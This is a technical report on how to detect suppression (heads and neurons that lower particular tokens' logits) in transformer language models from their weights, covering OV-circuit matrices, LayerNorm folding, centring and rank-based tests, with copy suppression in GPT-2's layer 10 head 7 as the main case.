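# Detecting suppression from the weights of attention heads and neurons

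## What suppression is and how it shows in the weights

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Many of its internal parts raise the scores of possible next tokens. Others lower the scores of particular tokens, often tokens whose scores earlier parts have just raised, which researchers call suppression. Suppression is easy to miss because a search for the parts that produce a correct answer can overlook a part that lowers that answer's score, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) warn in *Copy Suppression*.

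One way to look for suppression is to run the model on text and see which scores fall. Another is to examine the weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every text. Examining the weights requires an account of how a model turns its internal vectors into scores.

### From the residual stream to the logits

The models in this report are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream at each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes that the residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The layers alternate between attention layers, which consist of several heads working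 in parallel, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which consist of neurons.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding, W_U, turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. W_U has one row per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final residual stream vector. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results into probabilities that sum to one. Only differences between logits affect these probabilities. If a token's logit falls by 1 while the others stay the same, its odds relative to each other token fall to 1/e, or about 37%, of what they were.

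An attention head does two jobs. It first spreads a fixed budget of attention, weights that sum to one, over the current position and the earlier ones, by comparing the vector at the current position with the vectors at the others. Two of its matrices, the query and key matrices, govern that comparison. Two more, the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O, determine what the head writes once it has settled where to attend. If position i gives weight A_ij to position j, and x_j is the residual stream at j, the head adds to position i the vector

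Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The attention weights appear here only as multipliers, so the vector the head fetches from position j is W_O W_V x_j, whatever made it attend there. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat a head as two separable circuits, a query-key (QK) circuit for where it attends and an output-value (OV) circuit for what it writes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the same split as standard.

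A neuron has a vector of input weights, w_in, and a vector of output weights, w_out. It takes the dot product of w_in with the residual stream, adds a bias, applies a nonlinear function to get its activation, a, and adds a times w_out to the stream. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) describe the input weights as determining when the neuron fires and the output weights as determining what it does downstream. The two vectors can be related. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared them in 12 models and found some neurons that write more of the direction they read and others that reduce it.

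### Copy suppression

Given the prefix "All's fair in love and", the early layers of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predict "love", because words that have already appeared in a text often appear again. The right continuation is "war". A head in a later layer attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" the top prediction. The same thing happens after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where the early layers predict "Adobe" but the right continuation is "passwords". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and break it into three steps: components in earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context, the suppressing head attends from the position of that prediction to the token's earlier occurrence, and the head writes a vector that lowers the token's logit.

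Why models acquire such heads is an open question. One possible explanation from McDougall and colleagues is that early layers learn to copy too freely and the suppressing heads form as a correction. They suggested examining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) do something close to this in *Copying Before Suppression*, using Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. Their test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the models give "John" a higher probability than "Mary". At its worst checkpoint, the model with 160 million parameters ranks the correct name above the repeated one on only 32% of prompts. Heads that copy the repeated name are already active by then. The head that later suppresses that name most puts less than 1% of its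 attention on the name's second mention at that checkpoint, and 93% at the end of training. Copying therefore develops before suppression, as the correction explanation requires, although Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data might produce the same order for other reasons.

A suppressing head cannot detect whether a copied token is wrong. In sentences of the Mary-and-John type, GPT-2 Small copies the correct name, and its suppressing heads lower that name's logit too, but not by enough to change the top prediction. Researchers first found these heads on narrow tasks, where the heads kept lowering the logit of the right answer. This behaviour made little sense until someone studied the heads on ordinary text.

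### Why a product of matrices can show it

The final residual stream x is a sum: the embedding e, plus the output a_h of every head h, plus the output m_l of every MLP layer l. W_U is linear, so it can act on each term separately:

logits = W_U x / s = (W_U e + Σ_h W_U a_h + Σ_l W_U m_l) / s

Here s stands for the normalisation that the model applies to x before the unembedding, which we treat for now as a common scale factor. Each component contributes W_U times whatever it wrote to the logits. This contribution is the component's direct effect, which excludes any effect it has by changing what later layers read. The decomposition is exact once s is known. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves this for the difference between the logits of two possible answers and uses it to measure how much each head contributes. In a Qwen model, 14 heads account for half of the direct swing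 and 46 account for 80%.

For a head, substituting the formula for its output gives a direct effect of Σ_j A_ij W_U W_O W_V x_j, before the division by s. The attention weights and the x_j depend on the text. The three matrices in between do not. What remains is to replace x_j, which holds whatever the earlier layers put there, with a fixed vector for the token at position j. Collect one such vector per vocabulary token as the columns of a matrix E, and the result is the full OV circuit:

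M = W_U W_O W_V E

M has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The column for "love" lists the change in every logit at a position that gives all its attention to "love". The diagonal entry in that column, in the row for "love", is the token's effect on its own logit. If a head performs the last step of copy suppression, its diagonal entries should be negative, and more negative than nearly all the other entries in their columns. For E, Elhage and colleagues used the raw embeddings, while McDougall and colleagues used the vectors that represent tokens after the first MLP layer. Either way, M has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000, so a test has to summarize it in a few numbers.

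As an invented example of how an entry of M changes the prediction, suppose the earlier layers give "love" a logit of 14 and "war" a logit of 13, which makes "love" 2.7 times as probable as "war". A head gives half its attention to "love", and M's column for "love" has −4 in the row for "love" and 0 in the row for "war". The head therefore lowers the logit of "love" by 0.5 × 4 = 2, to 12, which makes "war" 2.7 times as probable as "love". If the head had given "love" only a tenth of its attention, it would have lowered the logit by 0.4, and "love" would have stayed more probable.

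The off-diagonal entries of M can also show suppression, in which a head lowers the logits of tokens related to the one it attends to. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) tested heads in six models for 20 relations between tokens, such as country to capital, and for the suppressive variant of each, in which a head that attends to a country lowers the logit of its capital. They counted a head as implementing a relation if, for at least 15% of the relation's token pairs, the second token was among the few whose logits M raised most when the head attended to the first (or lowered most, for the suppressive variant). Of the heads that implemented any of these relations, between 20% and 36% implemented at least one suppressive relation. The threshold is lenient, but the result suggests that suppression in this broader sense is not limited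 to a couple of heads in GPT-2.

For a neuron, the product is W_U w_out, a list with one number per vocabulary token. The neuron's direct effect on the logits is this list times its activation a. In a suppression neuron's list, a small set of entries are strongly negative and the rest are close to zero. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that lowers the logits of tokens containing an open parenthesis. Such a neuron suppresses the same tokens every time it fires, whereas the tokens a head suppresses depend on the token it attends to. Heads are therefore better suited to copy suppression, which has to target whichever words appear in the context. A negative entry in W_U w_out lowers its token's logit only when a is positive, which some neuron designs do not guarantee.

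### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that a head suppresses names can mean three things: that its weights would lower a name's logit if the head attended to that name, that the head does attend to names in ordinary text and lowers their logits, or that the model would predict something different without the head. Each needs its own evidence, and M is direct evidence only for the first.

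Dahiya and Blondin's measurements suggest that a head can have a large effect on a logit but a small effect on the model's answer. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, their suppressing head gives the repeated name 93% of its attention and lowers that name's logit by 6.22. When they replaced the head's output with an average over other prompts (mean ablation), the correct name's lead over the repeated one shrank by 2.66 logits, but the model still preferred the correct name on 78% of prompts. In the one-billion-parameter model, the corresponding head lowers the repeated name's logit by 7.27, and without it the model is still right 99% of the time.

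The early checkpoint also illustrates the difference between weights and activity. The head's effect on the repeated name's logit is only −0.034 there, but we can't tell from this whether its output-value weights were already suppressive, because a head that barely attends to a token writes very little about it, regardless of M.

The weights alone do not fully determine when a head is active. McDougall and colleagues multiplied out the query and key matrices to see which predictions would draw attention to which tokens. But in an actual text, all the positions compete for attention, and earlier layers have filled their vectors with context. McDougall and colleagues concede that their idealised version does not fully reproduce the head's real attention, and that they cannot say precisely when, or how strongly, the head acts. Even a head with a perfectly suppressive M may be idle much of the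 time. Gurnee and colleagues point out that heads often put all their attention on the marker that opens a text. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector that the median head writes from that marker is 19.4 times shorter than its average for other tokens.

Neurons can also behave unexpectedly. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is in the set they suppress, which nobody could have predicted from W_U w_out. They guess that the neurons fire when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and so temper the prediction. This would make the neurons useful even though they often lower the probability of the correct token.

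Lowering a token's logit may not meaningfully change the model's predictions. If the token had a probability of one in a million, making it less likely barely changes the other probabilities. The outputs of other components can also change in response. When McDougall and colleagues removed heads that copy a name, the suppressing heads had less to suppress and lowered the name's logit less, which partly offset the removal. Similarly, removing one suppressing head can leave more for another head in a later layer to suppress.

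A negative diagonal in M is not enough to identify a head as a copy suppressor, because it is evidence only for the last of the three steps. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose output-value weights reverse much of what they read. They suggest that these heads may be clearing old information out of the residual stream to make room. Such a head could have a negative diagonal even if no earlier layer had predicted a copy.

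### What a test without data covers and misses

Working from weights is attractive because it covers the whole vocabulary. M has a column for every token, including those so rare that a sample of text might contain few or no instances of them. Elhelo and Geva observe that getting the same coverage by running the model might require running it on the whole training corpus, which takes a lot of compute and is impossible for many models because their training data are not public.

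A test on weights also doesn't require choosing a dataset, a choice that can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an older language model, and found what looked like a clear concept. The same neuron seemed to encode a different concept in a second dataset, and yet another in a third. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that findings from running a model depend on the inputs used and may not hold for others. M and W_U w_out do not depend on inputs.

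They have other limitations. When a head in a late layer reads from the position of "love", the vector there also contains information about the sentence from earlier layers, which the fixed vector in E omits. Operations that can't be reduced to pairs of tokens, such as those that depend on position or on whole idioms, never show up in M. Elhelo and Geva also found that their method recognised fewer heads in early layers, perhaps because those layers compute features for later layers and write little that W_U can translate into words.

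The product with W_U also misses any effect a component has through later layers or the scale factor s. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium with unusually large output weights and almost no effect on any logit through W_U. When they raised its activation, the final vector grew longer and the normalisation shrank everything else in it. The model became less certain of its prediction, but the ranking of the tokens stayed largely the same.

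## Preparing the matrices before scoring

The formula M = W_U W_O W_V E doesn't specify which vectors go into E, how to handle the normalisation inside the model, or how to scale and shift the rows of W_U. Some of these choices don't affect any later score, but others can make a suppressing head look like a copying head even though the model's predictions stay the same.

### Which vector stands for a token

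The raw embedding matrix, W_E, was a natural choice of E for Elhage and colleagues because their models had only one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. A first-layer head in such a model reads only embeddings, whereas a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small reads a stream that also includes the outputs of ten earlier layers.

McDougall and colleagues replace each token's raw embedding with an effective embedding. They pass the raw embedding through the first MLP layer with attention switched off and keep only the MLP's output. The resulting vector still depends on only one token. Earlier studies of GPT-2 Small had found that when later components use a token's identity, the first MLP's output often matters more than the raw embedding.

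They also subtracted each token's raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output, using 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. The model's average loss, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers evidently don't need the raw embedding. An M built from W_E would therefore describe how a head responds to a vector that the model can discard.

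This test supports dropping the raw embedding, but it doesn't show that the first MLP's output is enough for later heads, because the first attention layer's output stayed in the stream during the test. The effective embedding leaves that output out too. McDougall and colleagues measured how much this affects attention in the suppressing head they studied, head 7 of layer 10. They took the predictions that the head improved most and the two tokens it attended to most in each. When they kept only the part of each token's vector that lay along its effective embedding, attention to the token, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. The median fall was 0.06 when they replaced the effective embedding with the stream just before layer 10, taken from a run in which each token could attend only to itself and to the marker that opens the text. This second vector could also serve as E, but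 the comparison covers only where the head attends, so we don't know how much the columns of M would change.

Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that fire for one particular word or piece of a word are mostly in the first two layers. Some of these neurons respond differently to "on" as a separate word and "on" inside a longer one. The researchers suggest that the model uses these neurons to build an "extended" embedding with more capacity than the original. If the second layer contributes to this embedding, stopping after the first MLP is a convenient approximation.

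### Tied embeddings and false matches

GPT-2 uses tied embeddings, meaning each token's row of W_U is also its column of W_E. The product W_U W_E is therefore symmetric, so the direct path from embedding to unembedding raises the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" exactly as much as that of "Barack" after "Obama". Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a token's vector, which is always positive. This path therefore favors repeating the current token, and the model's layers have to compensate for this.

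With raw embeddings, tying can also make an unrelated head look like a suppressor. Consider an idealised head that reads part of the residual stream and writes the negative of what it read. Let P be the projection onto the part it reads, so that W_O W_V = −P. If u_t is token t's vector in the tied matrix, the token's diagonal entry in M is

M_tt = −u_t · P u_t = −‖P u_t‖²

If a head subtracts an orthogonal projection P of its input, and the model ties its embeddings, then raw embeddings give token t a diagonal entry of −u_t · P u_t, which cannot be positive. If the projected vectors are all about the same length, it is also the lowest entry in its column. A head that only clears old information out of the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues suspect some heads do, would then look like a perfect copy suppressor for the whole vocabulary. With effective embeddings, the entry becomes −u_t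 · P e_t, which need not be negative because e_t differs from u_t. The same is true of raw embeddings in a model without tying.

The same problem exists for attention. McDougall and colleagues multiplied out the query and key matrices with unembedding vectors on the query side, to represent a predicted token, and effective embeddings on the key side. For 95.72% of tokens, the largest entry in the token's row was the diagonal one, which is the entry for the token itself. In a tied model, a head that simply attends to similar vectors might produce the same result. As a control, they put effective embeddings on both sides, and the diagonal entries ranked much lower. A layer 3 head that does attend to duplicate tokens showed the opposite pattern. The suppressing head therefore seems to respond to a prediction of the token rather than to mere similarity between the two vectors.

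Tying might also cause genuine suppression. McDougall and colleagues speculate that suppressing heads could form to cancel the built-in push towards repetition. That can't be the full explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which have separate input and output matrices. Gurnee and colleagues did a similar check on neurons in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found largely the same pattern of prediction and suppression neurons as in GPT-2.

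Tying also affects which layers researchers compare with the vocabulary. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) break a neuron's weights into parts that each concern a few related tokens. Their main experiments include neurons as early as layer 4 of Gemma 2, which has tied embeddings. For Llama 3.1, they chose layers 18 and 22, where the residual stream aligns best with the unembedding.

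### Folding in LayerNorm

GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each layer reads it, and again before the unembedding. The operation is called LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ∗ (x − mean(x)) / sd(x) + b

The mean and standard deviation run over the coordinates of the vector x. The vectors γ and b are learned, and γ multiplies x coordinate by coordinate. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything here except the division by sd(x) is the same for every text, so it can be absorbed into the matrix that reads the result. For a matrix W with bias c, Gurnee and colleagues give the replacement as

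W′ = W diag(γ), c′ = c + W b

This is called folding. For a head's M, the γ of the head's own layer goes into W_V and the γ of the final normalisation goes into W_U. Subtracting the mean is also a fixed linear step. It removes any part of a vector that is equal in all coordinates, so deleting that part from everything the components write doesn't change the model's output. This deletion doesn't apply to a model whose normalisation doesn't subtract the mean, because there it would change the output.

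Leaving out γ can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a head writes the vector (2, 1) and a token's unembedding row is (1, −1). The dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, so the head appears to raise the token's logit. But if the final γ is (1, 3), the correct value is 2 − 3 = −1, so the head lowers the logit.

Folding also gives the head a constant term. Because attention weights sum to one, the value-side bias adds the same vector to the head's output whatever the head attends to. M omits this vector, which is reasonable for testing how a head treats different tokens, but it means a column of M is not quite the head's entire effect on the logits.

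What remains is the division by the standard deviation, which happens once when the head reads position j (call this divisor r_j) and again before the unembedding (the scale factor s from the previous section). If position j holds token t, its contribution to the logit of token k is

A_ij M_kt / (r_j s)

Both divisors are positive, so they change the size of the contribution but not its sign. They are also the same for every k, so McDougall and colleagues can ignore the scale when they rank the entries of a column.

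Comparisons between columns are less safe because r_j differs between tokens, and this affects eigenvalues. The matrix [[1, 0], [0, −1]] has eigenvalues 1 and −1, which sum to 0. Halving the second column changes them to 1 and −0.5, which sum to 0.5, although no entry has changed sign. A sensible precaution is to give all the columns of E the same standard deviation before multiplying. McDougall and colleagues do the equivalent for attention by rescaling the query and key inputs to a common length. The true r_j also depends on what earlier layers wrote at that position, so the precaution is exact only for a head in the first layer, and only with raw embeddings.

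Comparing heads in different layers is even harder. Elhage and colleagues warn that paths through different sets of normalisations aren't easily comparable. If one head has an entry of −4 and a head two layers later has an entry of −2, the first doesn't necessarily suppress twice as strongly.

### Centring the unembedding

Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding a constant to every entry in a column of M doesn't change the prediction. But it can change the signs of the entries and the eigenvalues of M.

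Take a vocabulary of two tokens and a head with

M = [[−1, 0], [0, −1]]

Attending to either token lowers that token's logit by 1 and leaves the other alone. Both eigenvalues are −1. The copying score, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, is −2/2 = −1, the most suppressive value possible. Now add 2 to every entry:

M = [[1, 2], [2, 1]]

Attending to a token now raises its own logit by 1 and the other token's by 2. The attended token's logit still falls by 1 relative to the other's, so the predictions are unchanged. But the eigenvalues are now 3 and −1, which gives a copying score of 2/4 = +0.5, and the diagonal has become positive. Someone who looked only at the copying score and the diagonal would conclude that the head copies.

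The cure is to subtract from each column its own average. The first column of the original matrix, (−1, 0), has an average of −0.5 and becomes (−0.5, 0.5). The first column of the shifted matrix, (1, 2), has an average of 1.5 and becomes the same thing. Both matrices turn into

M = [[−0.5, 0.5], [0.5, −0.5]]

with eigenvalues −1 and 0 and a copying score of −1. The order of the entries within each column was the same in all three matrices, so a test based on column ranks would have been right from the start.

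The columns of M can be centred without building M first. Subtracting the average row of W_U from every row centres them all, along with the list W_U w_out for every neuron. Gurnee and colleagues include this step in their standard preparation. TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, offers the same step, and McDougall and colleagues switched on all of its weight-processing options.

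Centring removes an arbitrary constant from each column, but a token with a negative centred entry can still become more probable. The entry compares the token with the plain average over the vocabulary, in which an obscure fragment of computer code counts as much as "the". Whether the token becomes more or less probable depends mostly on how its entry compares with those of the few tokens that were already likely. Those tokens differ between texts, so no fixed constant is right for every text. Suppose a centred column for "love" has −1 in the row for "love" and −3 in the row for "war", and these are the only plausible continuations. Attending to "love" would then make "love" more probable, despite its negative entry.

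### Dot product or cosine

Every entry of M or of W_U w_out is a dot product with a token's unembedding row. The dot product of u and v equals ‖u‖ ‖v‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Tokens with long unembedding rows therefore get entries of larger magnitude than tokens with short ones at the same angle. Dividing each entry by the two lengths leaves cos θ, which keeps the entry's sign but can change its rank.

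McDougall and colleagues note that function words such as "of" and "the" tend to have shorter unembedding vectors in GPT-2 Small than the average token. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 1. Its cosine is −0.9 with the unembedding vector of "the", which has length 2, and −0.4 with that of a rarer word, which has length 6. The dot products are −1.8 and −2.4, so the rarer word ranks as more suppressed by dot product, but "the" ranks as more suppressed by cosine. Function words are also prominent among the tokens that fail McDougall and colleagues' test of the diagonal, which uses dot products, and their short vectors could be part of the reason. The failure would still be a real feature of the model, because the dot product determines the change in the logit.

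Under-trained tokens, or "glitch tokens", rarely occur in the training data, and their vectors can end up with extreme lengths. They are a particular problem for the neuron tests that use kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails, because it raises each deviation from the mean to the fourth power. If a neuron's 50,000 logit effects follow a Gaussian, their kurtosis is 3 and their skew is 0. Moving one entry to 30 standard deviations below the mean raises the kurtosis to about 18.5 and lowers the skew to about −0.5. By these measures, the neuron now resembles a suppression neuron because of one token that may almost never appear in the model's input.

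Avrahamy and colleagues ran into this problem. Their method searches near a neuron's weight vector for directions whose dot products with the vocabulary have the highest possible kurtosis, and the search kept ending at glitch tokens. They still used the dot product but excluded known glitch tokens before starting. Gurnee and colleagues use the cosine to compute skew and kurtosis, and the dot product to describe a neuron's effect on the logits. The cosine stops an overlong vector from dominating the tail. But it also gives full weight to the direction of a near-zero vector, which training may barely have shaped.

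Gurnee and colleagues don't report how many neurons would change category under the other measure, so both are worth computing for a neuron near a cutoff. Any claim about how far a logit falls should use the dot product. Either measure requires folding and centring the unembedding first, because both steps change the lengths of its rows. Centring doesn't affect the skew or kurtosis of the dot products, since both statistics already subtract the mean, but it does change the cosines.

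### Working with a matrix that does not fit in memory

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so M has 2.5 billion entries for each head and takes up 10 GB at four bytes per entry. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small would need about 1.5 TB. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so M would take up 262 GB for a single head.

Fortunately M contains far less information than its size suggests. A head in GPT-2 Small passes everything it reads through a vector of 64 numbers, between W_V and W_O. Elhage and colleagues advise splitting such products at the narrowest point and leaving them split:

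M = (W_U W_O)(W_V E) = AB

A has 50,257 rows and 64 columns, and B has 64 rows and 50,257 columns. Together they hold 6.4 million numbers and take up about 26 MB. The column of M for a token is A times that token's column of B. A program can compute a thousand columns at a time, which takes about 200 MB. It records each token's diagonal entry and its rank within the column, then discards the batch before starting the next. About 50 batches cover the whole vocabulary without storing all of M at once.

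To centre M, one subtracts the average row of A from all its rows. To get cosines, one divides each row of A by the length of its token's unembedding vector, and each computed column of M by the length of the vector the head writes for that column's token. Computing only the diagonal takes even less computation, because each entry is one row of A times one column of B, which takes 64 multiplications. The eigenvalues can be computed from a 64-by-64 matrix built from A and B.

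Each neuron's list has only 50,257 numbers, but the lists for all 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium take up about 20 GB, twice as much as one head's M. Processing one layer at a time reduces this to about 0.8 GB.

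## Testing a head by the diagonal of its output-value circuit

When a copy-suppressing head attends to "love", it should lower the logit of "love" more than almost any other logit. The diagonal test checks this for every token in the vocabulary. It uses the matrix M, prepared as in the previous section, with effective embeddings on the input side and a folded, centred unembedding on the output side.

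### The procedure

For each token t:

1. Multiply the token's vector by W_V, W_O and W_U in turn. This gives column t of M.
2. Find the entry in row t, which is the token's effect on its own logit, and record its sign.
3. Record the entry's rank in the column, counting from the most negative:

r_t = 1 + (number of rows k with M_kt < M_tt)

A rank of 1 means that the token's own logit falls further than any other. A few statistics computed from every token's sign and rank summarize the whole head.

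Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a head with

M = [[−3, 0.5, 0.2], [0.4, −2, 0.1], [0.3, 0.6, 0.5]]

Column A is (−3, 0.4, 0.3). Attending to A lowers A's logit by 3 and slightly raises the other two, so A's diagonal entry is negative and has rank 1, the lowest in its column. Column B is (0.5, −2, 0.6), and its diagonal entry of −2 also has rank 1. Column C is (0.2, 0.1, 0.5). Its diagonal entry is positive and the highest in its column, so it has rank 3. The head suppresses A and B but copies C. Centring the columns changes the diagonal entries to about −2.23, −1.70 and 0.23, but their signs and ranks stay the same.

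The entries have to be ranked within each column, because suppression concerns one attended token's effects on different logits, whereas a row compares different attended tokens' effects on one logit. Ranking within row C, which is (0.3, 0.6, 0.5), would give C's entry rank 2 instead of 3. This mistake is easy to make because papers lay out the matrix differently. Elhelo and Geva, for example, give each attended token a row, so their matrices have to be ranked within each row.

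### Summarising over the vocabulary

The simplest summary is the share of tokens with a negative diagonal entry, which is 2/3 in the example. It needs only the diagonal, so it takes very little compute. But if the entries of a centred column are spread evenly around zero, half of them are negative, so a head unrelated to copying will score about 50%. This share also counts a token as suppressed when its logit falls by 0.1, even if ten thousand other logits fall further.

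A much stricter test is the share of tokens whose diagonal entry is among the 10 lowest in its column. In GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a randomly chosen entry has a 0.02% chance of being in the bottom 10, so about ten tokens would pass by chance. However, ranks don't measure size, so dividing M by a thousand would leave them unchanged even though the head would then have almost no effect on any prediction. A token whose logit falls sharply can also miss the bottom 10 if the logits of a dozen related tokens fall slightly further.

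Widening the cutoff to the bottom 5% solves the problem of related tokens, but it includes about 2,500 entries per column, so a token can pass even when thousands of other logits fall further than its own. A high share at this cutoff shows that the head lowers tokens' own logits, but not that it targets those tokens specifically.

The mean diagonal entry, −1.5 in the example, does account for the size of the entries. The mean times the number of tokens is the trace of M, which the next section connects to the eigenvalues. But a few extreme entries can dominate the mean. Suppose 10 tokens in a vocabulary of 1,000 have entries of −100 and the other 990 have entries of +0.5. The mean is about −0.5, although the head copies 99% of the vocabulary. The median is worth computing as well because extreme entries affect it less, and here it is +0.5.

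Tokens with long vectors are the most likely to distort a mean. Elhelo and Geva object for the same reason to describing a head by the largest entries in M. They first pick the tokens whose vectors the head lengthens by the largest factor, then find the largest entries among those tokens' logit effects. They compared the resulting token pairs with the pairs that have the largest entries in all of M. In GPT-2 XL, an average of 1% of the pairs on the combined list were on both lists.

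All these summaries count every token equally, however rare, so they measure shares of the vocabulary rather than of running text. A head that suppresses only one class of tokens, such as first names, may also barely affect them, because names are a small part of the vocabulary. Computing the summaries separately for names, common words and numbers would reveal such a head.

### The result for head L10H7

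McDougall and colleagues ran the test on head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small (L10H7). The diagonal entry was among the 10 most negative in its column for 84.70% of tokens, or about 42,600, whereas about ten would be expected by chance. It was in the bottom 5% for 98.86% of tokens, which is all but about 570.

They conclude that the head suppresses almost all of the vocabulary. The 98.86% figure supports this if suppressing a token means lowering its logit more than most others. If it means singling the token out, the better figure is 84.70%, which is still very high.

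Using effective embeddings makes the result more convincing. With raw embeddings in a model that ties them, a head that merely erases what it reads could pass the test for nearly every token, as the previous section showed. L10H7 passed with the first MLP's output as its input, where the algebra doesn't guarantee a negative diagonal. The result also holds fairly well on real text, where the share in the bottom 10 was 78.24% for tokens that received substantial attention.

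### Function words and other exceptions

Many of the tokens the head fails to suppress are function words. McDougall and colleagues list 28 of the least suppressed tokens, including three forms each of "of", "the" and "its". GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a capital or a leading space. The list also includes "that", "for", "in", "to" and "a", the less common "nevertheless", and the marker that opens a text. A weak effect for the marker is unsurprising, because idle heads often attend to it.

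The same discussion gives a third figure, with 92.59% of tokens counted as suppressed and 3,724 exceptions, but doesn't state the cutoff. It can't be either of the cutoffs above, which leave about 7,700 and 570 exceptions, so the 92.59% shouldn't be combined or compared with the other two percentages.

McDougall and colleagues list ten random tokens from the 3,724 exceptions: "plainly", "utterly", "enhance", "obtaining", "entire", "Before", "eering", ".)", "holding" and "unnamed". They say that many of the exceptions are connectives and few are nouns. In this sample, only "Before" is a connective, and most of the others are adverbs, verbs or adjectives. Ten tokens are too few to settle much, but "function words" seems to describe the most extreme exceptions better than the thousands of milder ones.

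The exceptions are compatible with three theories of why suppressing heads form, so they don't show which is right. If the heads correct early layers that copy too freely, function words need little correction, because seeing "the" once doesn't make another "the" more likely. If the heads cancel the push towards repetition in models with tied embeddings, function words need less cancelling, because their short vectors make that push weak. McDougall and colleagues also consider a third theory, that the heads keep the model from becoming overconfident. Once a prediction is nearly certain, raising its probability further lowers the loss only slightly if it is right and raises the loss a lot if it is wrong. Short vectors might make predictions of function words less confident to begin with, which would leave the heads less to correct.

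### Why vector length matters

A short vector can also push a token down the ranking through geometry alone, as an idealised head shows. Suppose the head multiplies everything it reads by −a, where a is a positive number, so that W_O W_V = −aI, with I the identity matrix. Suppose also that the model ties its embeddings and that the head reads raw embeddings, so that E is the transpose of W_U. Then

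M = W_U (−aI) W_Uᵀ = −a W_U W_Uᵀ

Each entry is −a times the dot product of two tokens' unembedding vectors:

M_kt = −a u_k · u_t = −a ‖u_k‖ ‖u_t‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. On the diagonal, the two vectors are the same and cos θ = 1, so

M_tt = −a ‖u_t‖²

Every diagonal entry is negative, but its size depends on the length of the token's vector. If one token's vector is half as long as another's, the head lowers its logit by a quarter as much. Rescaling the columns of E to a common length, to imitate the normalisation before the head, removes one of the two factors of ‖u_t‖. The head then lowers the logit of the token with the shorter vector by half as much as the other's.

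Length affects ranks too. Attending to t lowers the logit of another token k more than t's own when M_kt < M_tt. Substituting the formulas and dividing by −a‖u_t‖, which reverses the inequality, gives

‖u_k‖ cos θ > ‖u_t‖

Token k therefore outranks t in t's own column if its vector is long enough and points in a similar enough direction. For instance, let the vector of "the" have length 1, let that of "these" have length 2, and let the cosine between them be 0.6. Then, with "the" first,

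M = −a [[1, 1.2], [1.2, 4]]

Attending to "the" lowers the logit of "the" by a and the logit of "these" by 1.2a, so "the" has rank 2 in its own column. Attending to "these" lowers the logit of "these" by 4a and the logit of "the" by 1.2a, so "these" has rank 1 in its own column. A token with a short vector may have dozens of neighbours with longer vectors and so drop out of the bottom 10, even though the head treats every direction the same way.

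Ranking by cosine tests how far short vectors explain L10H7's exceptions. In the idealised head, dividing each entry by the lengths of the two vectors leaves −a cos θ, which is lowest on the diagonal, so every token gets rank 1. If the function words in L10H7 move to the bottom of their columns when ranked by cosine, their short vectors are enough to explain the exceptions. If they don't, something in the head's weights exempts them from suppression.

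A real head cannot multiply its whole input by −a. L10H7 passes everything through 64 dimensions, while the residual stream in GPT-2 Small has 768. At best, it could multiply its input by −aP, where P is a projection onto 64 dimensions, as in the previous section's example. The formulas would then use the lengths and angles of the projected vectors. The head could still fail to suppress a word with a long vector if most of that vector lies outside the 64 dimensions.

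### Suppression of related tokens

The diagonal test checks whether a head suppresses the exact token it attends to, but the wrong prediction is often a different form of the same word. In an example from McDougall and colleagues, a text mentions "prisons" and the model is later inclined to predict "prison". L10H7 attends to "prisons" and lowers the logit of "prison". In another text, it attends to "VR" without a leading space and suppresses "VR" with one.

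Tokenization can also put the useful entry of M off the diagonal. GPT-2 has a single token for "Berkeley" with a leading space. Without the space, as at the start of a text, the word splits into "Ber" and "keley". When the model later seems about to repeat the name, the head attends to "keley", but the token to suppress is the whole word with its space. The useful entry is therefore in the column for "keley" and the row for " Berkeley".

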